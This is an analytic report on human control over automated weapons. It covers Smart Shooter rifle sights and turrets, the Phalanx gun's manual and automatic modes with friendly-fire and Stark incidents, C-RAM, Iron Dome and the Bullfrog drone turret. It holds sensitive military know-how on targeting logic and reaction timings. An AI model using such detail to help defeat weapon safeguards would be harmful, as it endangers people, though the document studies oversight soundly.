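The sight gives a shooter slightly longer to reconsider than an ordinary rifle does, and how much longer depends on how long the computer waits before firing. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and more if they have to think about it. If the computer waits half a second, the shooter can respond only to changes in the first half of that time. A wait of a tenth of a second is too short for any response.

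The turrets are a harder case because the soldier's finger is not on the trigger. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), a brochure for its remote-controlled rifle station, lists a "remote trigger unit", which presumably works the trigger when the operator presses a control. If the operator must hold the control down, letting go could cancel the shot, as it should on a rifle. If one press is enough, the computer may still fire after the operator lets go, unless the operator can unlock the target in time. Neither the company nor the army seems to have said which applies to the turrets.

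Abu Hishesh told Min that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". This suggests a single press, though a resident watching from the camp could not see how long the soldier held the button. The delay between pressing and firing is also probably shorter on a turret than on a handheld gun, since a motor keeps the turret's gun on the target and the computer does not have to wait for shaky hands to settle. Whatever the button does, a soldier at al-Aroub may therefore have almost no time to reconsider after pressing it.

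It is better to decide before pressing anything, since a soldier in a tower facing people with stones can usually watch for several seconds, or a minute, first. The greater risk may be that the sight makes soldiers more willing to press. On its website, Smart Shooter (2025) promises police and soldiers facing a hostage-taker the "reassurance" that the computer will fire only at the best moment. A soldier who trusts that promise may look less carefully for bystanders, which would be a form of automation bias.

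### What is automatic in the turrets

Nearly all of this detail concerns the company's rifle sights, and it is uncertain how much applies to the turrets. In *Smart Shooter develops SMASH Hopper to be mounted on armored vehicles*, a Smart Shooter vice-president told The Jerusalem Post that the company had taken the "same system" as its rifle sight and "put it on a remote-controlled station". But that station carries a rifle, and the 2026 brochure does not mention launchers for gas or sponge-tipped bullets.

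Mor's description of the turrets at al-Aroub closely matches the rifle sight and is the best link between them. According to Mor, soldiers there follow people in a crowd and lock on to one of them, and the system fires only after algorithms have assessed factors such as wind, distance and velocity. The turrets therefore very probably track targets and time their shots by computer, though the evidence for the timing comes mainly from the maker.

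Mor also said that a person selects both the target and the type of round, and that there is always "a man in the loop". A company facing criticism has good reason to say this, but the Associated Press also described soldiers firing at selected targets by pressing a button, and nobody who has seen the controls seems to have contradicted this. There are no public details about whether anyone besides the operator must approve a shot.

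Some accounts go well beyond this evidence. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the system "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". Both this entry and Who Profits call the turret a machine gun, although they list only crowd-control rounds. Min writes of "autonomous guns" but, in the same article, quotes Mor on the soldier pressing the trigger. Human Rights Watch more carefully called the turrets remote-controlled, though in a warning about autonomous weapons.

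When the sight fires, the shooter has already locked on to the target and is squeezing the trigger while keeping the crosshairs on it. IMPO's *A 'Guaranteed Hit' for Army Assault Weapons* says that if a target moves suddenly, the system "will fire automatically once the shot lines up", which out of context sounds like a weapon that chooses to shoot.

The turrets use AI, if the term covers software that recognises and follows objects in video. Ehrlich's patent, which he applied for in 2012, relies on outlines, movement and heat, methods engineers had used for years without calling them AI. Who Profits says the company now uses machine learning, which may make the tracking more reliable in a crowd. Neither method requires the software to choose whom to shoot.

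The company has at least considered letting the software make that choice. Ehrlich describes a mode for soldiers who are charging an enemy and have no time to lock on to a target. The shooter holds the trigger, and the system allows fire only at things it flags as suspicious, such as a moving figure or a muzzle flash. In a street full of people running from tear gas, it could flag almost everyone. The 2026 brochure lists "Automatic & Manual" engagement but doesn't define either term. "Automatic" may mean only that the computer times the shot. There is no evidence that the turrets have the charging mode, and inventors often patent features they never build.

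The patent also covers face recognition, which could help the sight find a target again after losing it. The army uses face recognition at checkpoints in Hebron, but nobody seems to have found a connection between its use there and the sight.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that better aim and the absence of emotion might reduce violence. But he thought that without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force. The equipment to do so already exists. Smart Shooter sells a remote-controlled station for rifles, and the guns on the Gaza fence have fired live rounds for years. The main safeguard in the West Bank is the army's own choice of ammunition.

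### Whether the turrets are still in use

English-language reporting does not show whether the turrets are still in use in 2026. Agence France-Presse asked the army about them in early 2024 and got no comment, according to eNCA's *West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by omnipresent Israeli surveillance*. Who Profits describes all three sites in the present tense, but the only date it gives for any of them is September 2022.

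Two reports from the Palestinian news agency WAFA describe army raids on al-Aroub in 2026. In February soldiers fired volleys of tear gas, and several people suffered from its effects, according to *Several suffocate amid heavy tear gas firing by Israeli forces near Hebron* (2026). In March the army used gas, stun grenades and live ammunition and shot a child in the foot, according to *Child shot, dozens suffer suffocation during Israeli raid on Al-Arroub camp* (2026). Neither report mentions the turrets. The army may have taken them down, or residents may be so used to them that they are no longer news. The army does not seem to have published any results from the trial or said that it is over.

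## The Phalanx naval gun and its automatic mode

As far as outsiders can tell, a person has consented to every shot from the South Korean and Israeli guns. Nobody disputes, however, that the American Phalanx can fire by itself. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from one of the US Navy's weapons laboratories, describes such guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". In February 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode fired with nobody at the trigger and hit an American battleship.

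The argument for automatic fire is that a crew may have too little time to respond, so it is stronger for fast missiles than for slow ones. Yet in the deadliest failure involving the gun, the crew tracked the attacking aircraft for eight minutes and never took the gun out of stand-by.

### From first contact to cease-fire

The need for such a gun became obvious in October 1967, when missiles from Egyptian patrol boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. According to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval guns, navies had until then prepared mainly to shoot down aircraft and had no defence against a small missile flying low and fast. General Dynamics took a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun from an army anti-aircraft vehicle and combined it with two radars and a computer. The aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received the first production guns in 1980, and by 2007 the navies of 22 countries had about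 900 Phalanx guns.

The whole Phalanx system sits on one mount under a white dome. The ship supplies electricity, cooling water and data on its heading, but the gun can find and hit a target without the ship's main combat system.

The upper radar on the original version turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps every direction about every two-thirds of a second. It can detect an approaching missile about 18 kilometres away. The computer then starts tracking the object and applies the three tests described earlier: whether it is closing, whether its path could hit the ship, and whether its speed is within the set limits.

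Sources describe the second test differently. According to SIPRI, the computer checks whether the object will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path. According to the NavWeaps essay that SIPRI cites for this, the computer checks whether the object can manoeuvre to hit the ship. A friendly aircraft on course to pass a kilometre astern would be safe under SIPRI's version, but might not be under the essay's. The essay is closer to the original information, though neither source quotes a manual.

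Under either version, the tests cannot distinguish friend from enemy. Like most close-in guns, Phalanx does not read IFF (identification friend or foe) signals, so a friendly jet counts as a threat if it flies low towards the ship at a speed within the limits.

The lower radar locks on to the target at a distance of about nine kilometres, and the gun opens fire at a little under four. The radar then tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the barrels until the two meet. According to NavWeaps, the third round fired is usually on target. This correction cannot be the reason, since the third round leaves the barrel before the first has travelled 50 metres, so either the initial aim is very good or the claim is exaggerated.

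The computer also determines when to stop firing. It treats a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or ceases fire. The computer can handle up to six threats. In automatic mode, the machine carries out every step of the engagement sequence except authorisation, which people have already given for anything that passes the tests.

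### What the crew decides in advance

The crew can set the gun to stand-by, in which it will not engage anything, or to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode the computer still finds the target, applies the tests and aims. It then signals a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires.

In manual mode, a human must press a button to fire, but the early guns had no camera. The operator at the panel saw what the radar had measured, much the same information the computer had used. An operator who also knew from a radio call or another console what the object was could catch a mistake. Without that knowledge, the operator's approval added very little scrutiny.

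Automatic mode keeps the human on the loop, rather than out of it, only if somebody is watching. The gun has a manual override, according to *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a Federation of American Scientists guide last updated in 2003. Early guns had a standard crew of three. Later versions may have a single sailor at a monitoring station, although changing the ammunition takes at least two more people. Supervision may therefore depend on one person's attention.

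Of all the settings, the speed limits come closest to a rule about whom the gun may shoot. A high minimum speed protects helicopters and light aircraft, but it would also exempt a propeller-driven attack drone, which flies at around 50 metres per second. If the crew lowers the limit to catch the drone, helicopters become possible targets too. The actual limits do not seem to be public.

Software and mechanical stops prevent the gun from firing into its own ship. Published descriptions do not mention similar protection for nearby ships. Fixed stops could not protect them because they move, so the crew would have to keep updating the sector where the gun is blocked from firing, or switch out of automatic mode when a friendly ship came too close.

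The Phalanx has two control panels, one near the gun for checks and one in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's weapons. According to SIPRI, a commander decides whether to activate the weapon and can stop it at any time. In practice, a more junior officer may make that decision. On an American warship in the 1980s, the tactical action officer ran the combat information centre when the captain was elsewhere, and a technician worked the panel.

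On some later installations, the ship's central command system can take over the gun's radars and control its mode and "doctrine", the preset rules it operates under. FAS does not explain whether a person must confirm each change of mode. If the rules could switch the gun to automatic when the radar detected a certain kind of threat, the human decision would have been made even earlier, by whoever wrote or loaded the rules.

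### How many seconds a person has

According to a second NavWeaps page, the version that entered service in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres in automatic mode and opens fire at about 3,600 metres. Its rounds are effective only to about 1,490 metres. These distances determine how much time the gun leaves its crew, as shown below for a target flying straight at the ship at constant speed.

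| Target's speed | From ranking to opening fire | From opening fire to impact | Inside effective range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 m/s, a low-flying jet | 31 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 850 m/s, about 2.5 times the speed of sound | 6.5 seconds | 4 seconds | just under 2 seconds |

The gun probably starts firing so far outside its effective range because the missile keeps approaching while the bullets are in the air. A round takes about a second and a half to travel 1,490 metres, and in that time the faster missile covers nearly 1,300. To hit it at the edge of effective range, the gun has to fire when the missile is about 2,800 metres away. Opening fire at 3,600 metres leaves a moment to correct the aim.

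If the gun is in manual mode and the operator needs two seconds to see the recommendation and press the button, the slower missile will be 3,000 metres away by then. Ten of the 12 seconds will remain, so an alert operator could probably defend a ship against one such missile. The faster missile will already be within 1,900 metres, and half the available time will have gone. Several missiles arriving together from different directions would be worse, because the operator might need to approve firing at each one.

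Automatic mode is nearly essential against fast missiles and salvos. Against a single slow missile, its main advantage is that it doesn't require an alert operator. That advantage is considerable, because a crew may spend months at sea without an attack and then have half a minute's warning.

A supervisor who wants to stop a mistake in automatic mode has the same limited time. Between the ranking of a slow missile and the first shot, there are 18 seconds to notice the track, identify it and stop the gun. Calling the contact on the radio would use up nearly all of that time. In 1987 the standard first warning from American ships in the Persian Gulf stated the contact's course and speed, gave the warship's bearing and range from the contact, and asked the contact to identify itself. It ran to more than 40 words, which take almost 20 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace, and the pilot would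 then still have to answer.

The crew therefore has to identify aircraft with the ship's larger radars, IFF and radio well before they come within Phalanx's range. A supervisor can easily recognise a track already marked as friendly in 18 seconds, but can rarely identify an aircraft in that time if the crew has not already done so.

Firing at the wrong thing also wastes ammunition. On later versions, a full magazine holds 1,550 rounds and lasts about 20 seconds at the top rate of fire. A gun that empties its magazine at a decoy can't fire at the next missile until it is reloaded, which takes up to five minutes and took 10 to 30 minutes on the original gun.

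The navy's own database shows that Phalanx guns were available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time from 1997 to 1999. The gun had done well in earlier trials. In 1975 a prototype on an unmanned hulk shot down every missile fired at it, and in 1977 another picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy jamming. The published accounts of these trials do not mention any test of whether the gun would hold its fire when a friendly aircraft flew past.

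### The *Stark*, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi Mirage fighter was flying south, as Iraqi aircraft often did when looking for ships to attack. The official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form, gives a minute-by-minute account. *Stark*'s crew tracked the aircraft continuously from 21:01. At about 21:05 it turned towards the ship from some 60 kilometres away, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The aircraft launched one Exocet missile at about 21:07 and a second about a minute later. Both hit the ship at about 21:09.

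The Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack. Neither the tactical action officer nor the senior technician on watch even put it into manual mode. The sailor who should have been at its panel had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, with the technician's permission but without telling the officers on watch. At 21:04 the technician sent someone to find him. Nobody was on duty at the weapons control officer's seat either. With the first missile in the air, an ensign hurried to take the seat, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up.

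At about 21:08 the crew twice radioed the pilot to ask who he was. A lookout saw the first missile coming and reported it, but the message did not reach the tactical action officer, and nobody ordered any weapon to fire.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account soon after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, he said the gun had been in manual mode and that he could not switch it to automatic in time. The inquiry contradicts his claim that the gun was in manual mode. A chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* differs from both, stating that the crew placed the gun in stand-by at about 21:08. In all three accounts, the gun was not in automatic mode. The inquiry deserves the most trust, since its investigators questioned the watch under formal rules within three weeks, whereas the captain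 was speaking to reporters while his career was at risk.

Brindel told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This was a reasonable fear, because the gun cannot read IFF and the Gulf was full of helicopters and airliners. But a captain who keeps the gun in manual has to make sure that somebody can use it by hand, and on *Stark* nobody was at the panel.

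Automatic mode alone might not have saved the 37 men who died. NavWeaps, which also misdates the attack to March, says that Phalanx failed because it was not turned on, but there were at least two other obstacles. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and on this class of frigate the gun stands near the stern, behind the ship's superstructure. The crew also had to turn the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, and they never did.

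The gun may also have been unreliable. It had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measured the barrel's elevation. Brindel knew about the fault but did not report it formally, because his staff had told him that the gun would still work in an emergency setting and that a part was on order. The crew had last test-fired the gun on 22 March and were overdue to do so again, partly because they wrongly believed they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas.

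The rules of engagement allowed the crew to get the gun ready. They gave a captain the right to use necessary force in self-defence, and added: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." But the crew did not believe the aircraft might attack them. The tactical action officer expected it to fly past, and when a sailor asked at 21:03 to warn the pilot, the officer told him to wait. The censored copy blacks out the investigators' opinions, including any on whether the gun could have stopped the missiles. Brindel and the tactical action officer were both reprimanded and left the navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

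The errors in this case were human, as the gun had no chance to make any. The case supports automatic fire in one respect, because a gun in automatic mode can fire without an operator at his post. But it also shows that the mode still needs a lot of human work, such as repairing a wire or turning the ship.

### Three accidents with friendly forces

*Stark* lost men because its gun did not fire. In the next few years Phalanx guns hit two friendly ships and an aircraft.

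In October 1989 the American cargo ship *El Paso* was firing its Phalanx in a routine exercise with the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, about 80 miles off the coast of Virginia. Rounds or fragments from the gun hit two people aboard *Iwo Jima* and killed its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley. In its first statement, the navy did not give the gun's mode or say who had ordered it to fire, so it is impossible to divide the blame between the crew and the computer. The rounds are solid metal and can fly about 5,500 metres, more than three times their effective range, so any ship within that distance and in the line of fire is in danger, whichever mode the gun is in. Somebody had to choose how far apart the two ships would be and in which direction the gun could shoot.

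On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett* hit the battleship *Missouri*. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, *Missouri* and other ships were shelling an Iraqi-occupied island when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile from the shore. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot it down. *Missouri* had meanwhile launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar. *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former second-in-command estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Three bounced off, and the fourth went through a thin wall and a guest cabin and probably fell into the sea. There were no casualties.

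The Department of Defense does not say what the malfunction was. According to the published tests, the gun should have ignored the chaff, because the cloud drifts at the speed of the wind, far more slowly than any missile. The software may have misjudged the speed of the shapeless cloud, or the crew may have set the minimum target speed too low. Either way, a person decided to put the gun in automatic mode, but nobody approved this target. The gun fires at least 50 rounds a second, so a quick burst is over before a supervisor can react.

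Manual mode might well have prevented this. *Jarrett*'s crew knew that a friendly battleship was close by, and an operator would only have needed to notice that the barrels were pointing towards it.

There may not have been a missile in the air at the time. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a second alarm that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left and with *Jarrett* in company. Another British destroyer, *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, took it for a missile launch and warned the other ships. *Missouri* then launched chaff. If *Jarrett*'s gun fired during this second alarm, the accident began when people mistook smoke for a missile launch, and the computer then misidentified the chaff. The Pentagon's official account relies partly on one officer's memory and may have combined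 the two alarms.

The third accident happened in manual mode. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* for Phalanx gunnery practice. The gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yūgiri* picked them up within minutes.

Early reports blamed the shootdown on a mechanical failure, but the investigation found human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. According to NavWeaps, the radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, and a review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* repeats the board's conclusion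 in nearly the same words, so it is probably not an independent source. It also blames the gun's autonomy for the loss of the aircraft, which contradicts its own account of the board's findings.

The length of the tow cable affects how bad the officer's mistake was. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the longer cable would have put the target about 23 seconds behind the aircraft, so the officer only had to wait. The shorter one would have left little more than half a second, too short to time an order safely, and the mistake would have been holding the exercise at all. The board's finding makes more sense if the cable was long.

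This error was both human and technical. The aircraft was flying low towards the ship at a plausible speed, so the computer had no basis for selecting the target behind it instead, and the gun would probably have fired in automatic mode too. Manual mode exists so that a person can stop the gun from firing in such a case. The sky was clear and the crew knew that an American aircraft was towing the target, but the officer consented to firing.

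The problem also predates automation. The NavWeaps essay describes a gunnery practice on an American destroyer in 1967, when the radar-guided gun director locked on to the tow cable and began following it towards the towing aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along. The operators had been warned that the radar might follow the cable.

### Cameras, boats and the Red Sea

A later version of Phalanx added a thermal camera and software that can follow a target on video by day or night. The navy first tried it at sea in 1999 and was operating it on the frigate *Taylor* in 2000. The Japanese accident might have gone differently with such a camera, since an operator who checks the picture can see whether the gun is pointing at a jet or at a target two metres long.

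The camera also let the gun fire at small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, which the original version could not engage. A boat attack gives the crew far more time than a missile attack does. A boat at 40 knots needs nearly three minutes to cover 3,600 metres and more than a minute to cross the gun's effective range. In that time an operator can look at the boat, and somebody else can call it on the radio or fire a warning shot.

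Human identification is also far more necessary against boats than against missiles, because many harmless boats approach warships. A fishing boat with engine trouble and a boat carrying a bomb may follow the same course at the same speed. When used against boats, Phalanx is much closer to a remote weapon station than to an automatic missile defence.

The gun's manufacturer, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, blurs this distinction. Its *20mm M61A1 Gatling Gun* page lists fast boats among the targets and then describes Phalanx as capable of "completely autonomous" searching, evaluation, engagement and kill assessment. The page does not state that Phalanx picks out boats and fires on them unaided, though a reader could infer it. The camera would have much less purpose if Phalanx worked that way.

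The best-known recent use of the Phalanx against a missile came in January 2024, when the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships in the Red Sea. According to National Security Journal, a cruise missile got past the longer-range defences of the American destroyer *Gravely* and came within a nautical mile before the Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 metres per second, it would have reached the ship in about six seconds.

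The gun should succeed at roughly this distance, even though it sounds very late. A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, only slightly more than the published effective range. The gun could have opened fire at the usual distance and hit the missile a few seconds later.

It is unclear which mode the gun was in. National Security Journal's headline says that it "Thinks for Itself", but its account of the incident says the crew engaged the missile with the gun. That could equally mean that an operator pressed a button or that the crew had switched to automatic earlier. Neither the crew nor the computer seems to have made a mistake with the Phalanx, although the outer defences had let the missile through.

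### How often the gun is in automatic

SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, but this is still hard to check because the rules of engagement are mostly secret.

*Jarrett* had its gun in automatic mode during a war, within range of Iraqi missiles. *Yūgiri* had its gun in manual for an exercise with a friendly aircraft overhead. Brindel said manual was normal on *Stark*, which was patrolling near a war in which the United States was not a combatant. These incidents suggest that captains switch to automatic when they expect missiles and avoid it when they expect friendly forces, but three ships are too few to establish a rule, and Brindel had reason to defend himself. SIPRI describes a similar practice with the larger Aegis combat system, whose crews reserve full automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

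If that is right, the most important human decision about a Phalanx is the captain's forecast of whether an attack is more likely in the next few hours than a friendly aircraft on the wrong course. *Stark*'s officers made that judgement badly even with a good radar picture.

Much less is public about other countries' guns. The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job as Phalanx, and SIPRI groups the two together. General Dynamics claims that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out the whole sequence autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's assumption that such weapons generally fire under supervision without waiting for approval. The claim may rest on a narrower difference noted by NavWeaps: Phalanx has its radars, computer and gun on one mount, while many rivals spread them around the ship. That affects how easily a navy can install the weapon, but not whether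 a person must approve a shot. SIPRI says Russia has produced eight types of automatic air defence system, but it does not describe how Russian or Chinese crews set their naval guns.

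## Guns that defend bases and cities against rockets and drones

In May 2005 the US military put a Phalanx on a trailer and sent it to a base in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs. The headquarters there had urgently requested such a defence in June 2004, according to a Pentagon test office report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. Soldiers usually call the land version C-RAM, but it is also called Centurion and Land-based Phalanx Weapon System. It was still in service in July 2025, when Boyington (2025) filmed a crew test-firing one at Erbil in northern Iraq for *Land Phalanx Weapon System Crew Optimizes Defense Capabilities*.

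This gun can fire without anyone approving the target when it is on a ship, but on land a person confirms the target first, according to the US Army's accounts. The makers of newer turrets for shooting down drones also promise that a person decides whether to fire, though the same turrets are sometimes described as fully autonomous.

### What changes on land

A warship in open water has few bystanders around it, but a base may have a town on one side and its own aircraft overhead. The naval gun's solid rounds would come down in the town. The land gun therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. This greatly reduces the danger to people on the ground, but it does not protect the crew of a helicopter between the gun and its target.

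Classifying the target is easier here than at sea. A mortar bomb follows a predictable curve, so software can work out soon after launch where it will land. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, explains that the gun starts tracking a threat only if it endangers the area the gun protects. Friendly aircraft don't fly the path of a falling mortar bomb, and there is no reason to spare a mortar bomb. A person can help mainly by knowing what else is in the sky.

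### One rocket, from alarm to burst

Suppose insurgents launch a rocket from a few kilometres away. Several radars scan for it, including one that covers every direction out to about 7.5 kilometres. Software combines their readings to calculate where the rocket came from and where it is going. An alarm then sounds, normally only in the part of the base that is in danger. At Basra in 2009, a soldier, Private Dustin Clark, tracked several projectiles within seconds and then sounded the general alarm, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009).

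*C-RAM system protects deployed service members* (Klevemann, 2008) reports that an officer at Camp Victory in Baghdad spoke of a warning that gave people ten seconds to reach a bunker. *Base defense a joint effort* (Harding, 2010) reports an officer's estimate of three to five seconds at Basra. If a rocket comes in at 300 metres per second and the land gun has the same effective range as the naval one, a ten-second warning leaves about three and a half seconds before the gun should open fire. With a five-second warning, the rocket is already within range. The crew may see the track slightly before anyone hears the alarm.

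Somebody has to check the target in that time. In Baghdad, the crew had to confirm any incoming mortar bomb before the gun would fire (Alperin, 2009, *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*). The sergeant in charge of the operations cell used radar data to work out the bomb's type, speed and path. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) likewise describes "a human operator certifying the target". By 2020, each crew in such a cell had an officer, a sergeant and two junior soldiers (Meador, 2020, *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training*).

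The soldiers beside the gun seem to have much less say in when it fires. At Al Asad air base in western Iraq, a two-man team looked after each gun in 2021. One soldier, Kristian Kelly, called himself the gun's babysitter and said his team made "sure it's fed" (Smith, 2022, *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission*). During an attack, the gunners heard "Prepare to engage" over the radio, so the decision to fire probably came from the cell.

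The cell can also check for friendly aircraft. The Army's manual describes a network that shows all known aircraft nearby. Crews recognise friendly ones by IFF, by sight, or because they keep to agreed routes and heights. Under the normal setting, "weapons tight", a unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. A "hold fire" order stops the shooting in an emergency. The manual also suggests that the platoon leader sit in the base's operations centre, where the base commander can authorise engagements. This is meant to allow quick "clearance of fires", which probably refers to shooting back at the launch site, because the passage is about locating that site.

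After the crew consents, the gun aims, fires and corrects its aim automatically, as it does at sea. Kenney writes of the gun firing hundreds of rounds at one incoming munition. At the top rate of 75 rounds a second, 300 rounds take four seconds. The operator therefore consents once to everything the gun fires at a target, not separately to each burst. It is less clear whether, when five rockets arrived together, the crew had to confirm each one or could release the gun against the whole volley.

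Singer (2009) disagrees that anyone had to consent, writing in *In the Loop?* that C-RAM in Iraq and Afghanistan "already shoots down rockets and mortar fire without human command", but gives no source. The Army's accounts are probably better evidence. Although they come from its own press offices, they are cheerful articles about soldiers' jobs and do not seem to be answering critics. Both versions could be true if crews confirmed that a track was real and then let the gun fire by itself, or if some bases used automatic mode when under heavy attack.

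Even in the Army's version, the confirmation was a quick check of results that radars and software had already produced. This is less worrying than it would be at a border fence, because a crew that approves a false track wastes ammunition and puts aircraft at risk, while hesitating over a real one may let an incoming weapon hit a barracks.

### How well C-RAM worked

Klevemann reported that the system shot down 60 to 70 per cent of its targets in tests. The Pentagon's test office called it "very effective in reducing casualties", though the alarms probably prevented some of those casualties. But Defense Industry Daily reported that Taiwan decided in 2020 not to buy the gun after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed. The Pentagon may have meant that it had no data in the form Taiwan wanted, but either way outsiders cannot check the 60 to 70 per cent figure.

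In August 2021 attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without doing harm. The gun is not supposed to fire at rockets that will miss, so its success rate may be more fairly counted as one in two than one in five.

Drones made the crew's job harder because they can turn, they fly about as fast as light aircraft, and American bases use drones of their own. In January 2020 C-RAM crews preparing at Fort Sill in Oklahoma practised two drone scenarios each and had two chances at a live engagement. The officer in charge of the trainers told Meador that this was "familiarization training" that did not certify them for the task. Kelly's instructors thought he was unlikely to meet a drone, and his unit trained against a small one. On 5 June 2021 two larger, fixed-wing drones attacked Al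 Asad, and C-RAM shot down both. Smith calls them the first drones C-RAM shot down outside training.

Kelly's unit faced few threats. Smith counted about 40 during the deployment of around nine months, or roughly one a week. A soldier on 12-hour shifts spent more than 2,500 hours at the gun in that time. The crews knitted and did crosswords to pass the time, and the difficulty was staying ready for the few seconds when they had to respond to a threat.

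### Iron Dome's proposals and its officers' approval

Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles instead of bullets, but the human role is much the same. A battery has a radar, a control system and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*.

The control system predicts where each rocket will land. If a rocket is headed for a protected area, the system takes a few seconds to compare more than 800 ways of intercepting it, taking account of no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. It then presents the best one to the operator for approval, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. The interceptor launches as soon as the operator approves. The operator can also choose another plan or take over manually.

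In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, an officer identified as Lieutenant O, who ran a battery near Haifa, said he gave his crew "the approval to fire an interceptor against the target". He sometimes had only three to five seconds to do so. He had longer when the target was a reconnaissance drone, and once asked a superior for permission first.

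In three seconds, an officer can see whether a proposal looks odd on the map but cannot independently check the rocket's path. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* classes Iron Dome as having a human in the loop, and Lieutenant O's account fits that label. The lieutenant's approval seems most useful for saving interceptors and protecting aircraft, since the computer is far better at predicting where the rocket will fall.

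Lieutenant N commanded a southern battery on the morning of 7 October 2023. About 3,000 rockets crossed from Gaza in four hours, about one every five seconds. Several batteries shared the work, but rockets come in bursts, so one officer could easily have faced many at once. She told The Jerusalem Post that it was "all automatic in your head". This describes a trained crew acting by habit and does not show that the machine fired by itself. Neither officer mentioned a mode that launches without approval, and it is unclear whether crews used one that day.

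The crews are small. Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* describes five soldiers working a shift of about three and a half hours in a control trailer. In an older Ynet interview, an officer at Eilat recalled an interception when one other soldier and a technician were on duty and two newcomers were there to learn.

### The Bullfrog

Interceptor missiles cost far too much to fire at every cheap drone. An Iranian Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000 and an interceptor around $4 million, according to *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026). Bullets are much cheaper, but a person with a machine gun rarely hits a small drone. Several companies now sell turrets that aim automatically.

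The Bullfrog, from the American firm Allen Control Systems, carries an ordinary M240 machine gun. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), the turret detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator who must approve each shot, which puts a human in the loop. Janes, however, describes the turret as "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". The Defense Post lists both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes and mentions human authorisation.

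Most of this information comes from the maker, so the number of articles repeating it adds little evidence. The turret may well be able to fire by itself while its present customers require approval before it does. Its operator can already work from a remote control panel, so an automatic mode would be a small addition, as with the SGR-A1.

The Bullfrog's best-known result comes from an Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2025. It faced a drone swarm and destroyed all seven drones within range, according to a company press release reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Allen Control Systems’ Bullfrog defeats drone swarm during US Army test*. The M240 version reaches only about 800 metres, and any drones further away would not count as misses. The company also gives a cost per kill "as low as $10". If a round costs about a dollar, $10 buys less than a second of fire, so the figure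 can only be a best case. It also excludes the cost of the turret.

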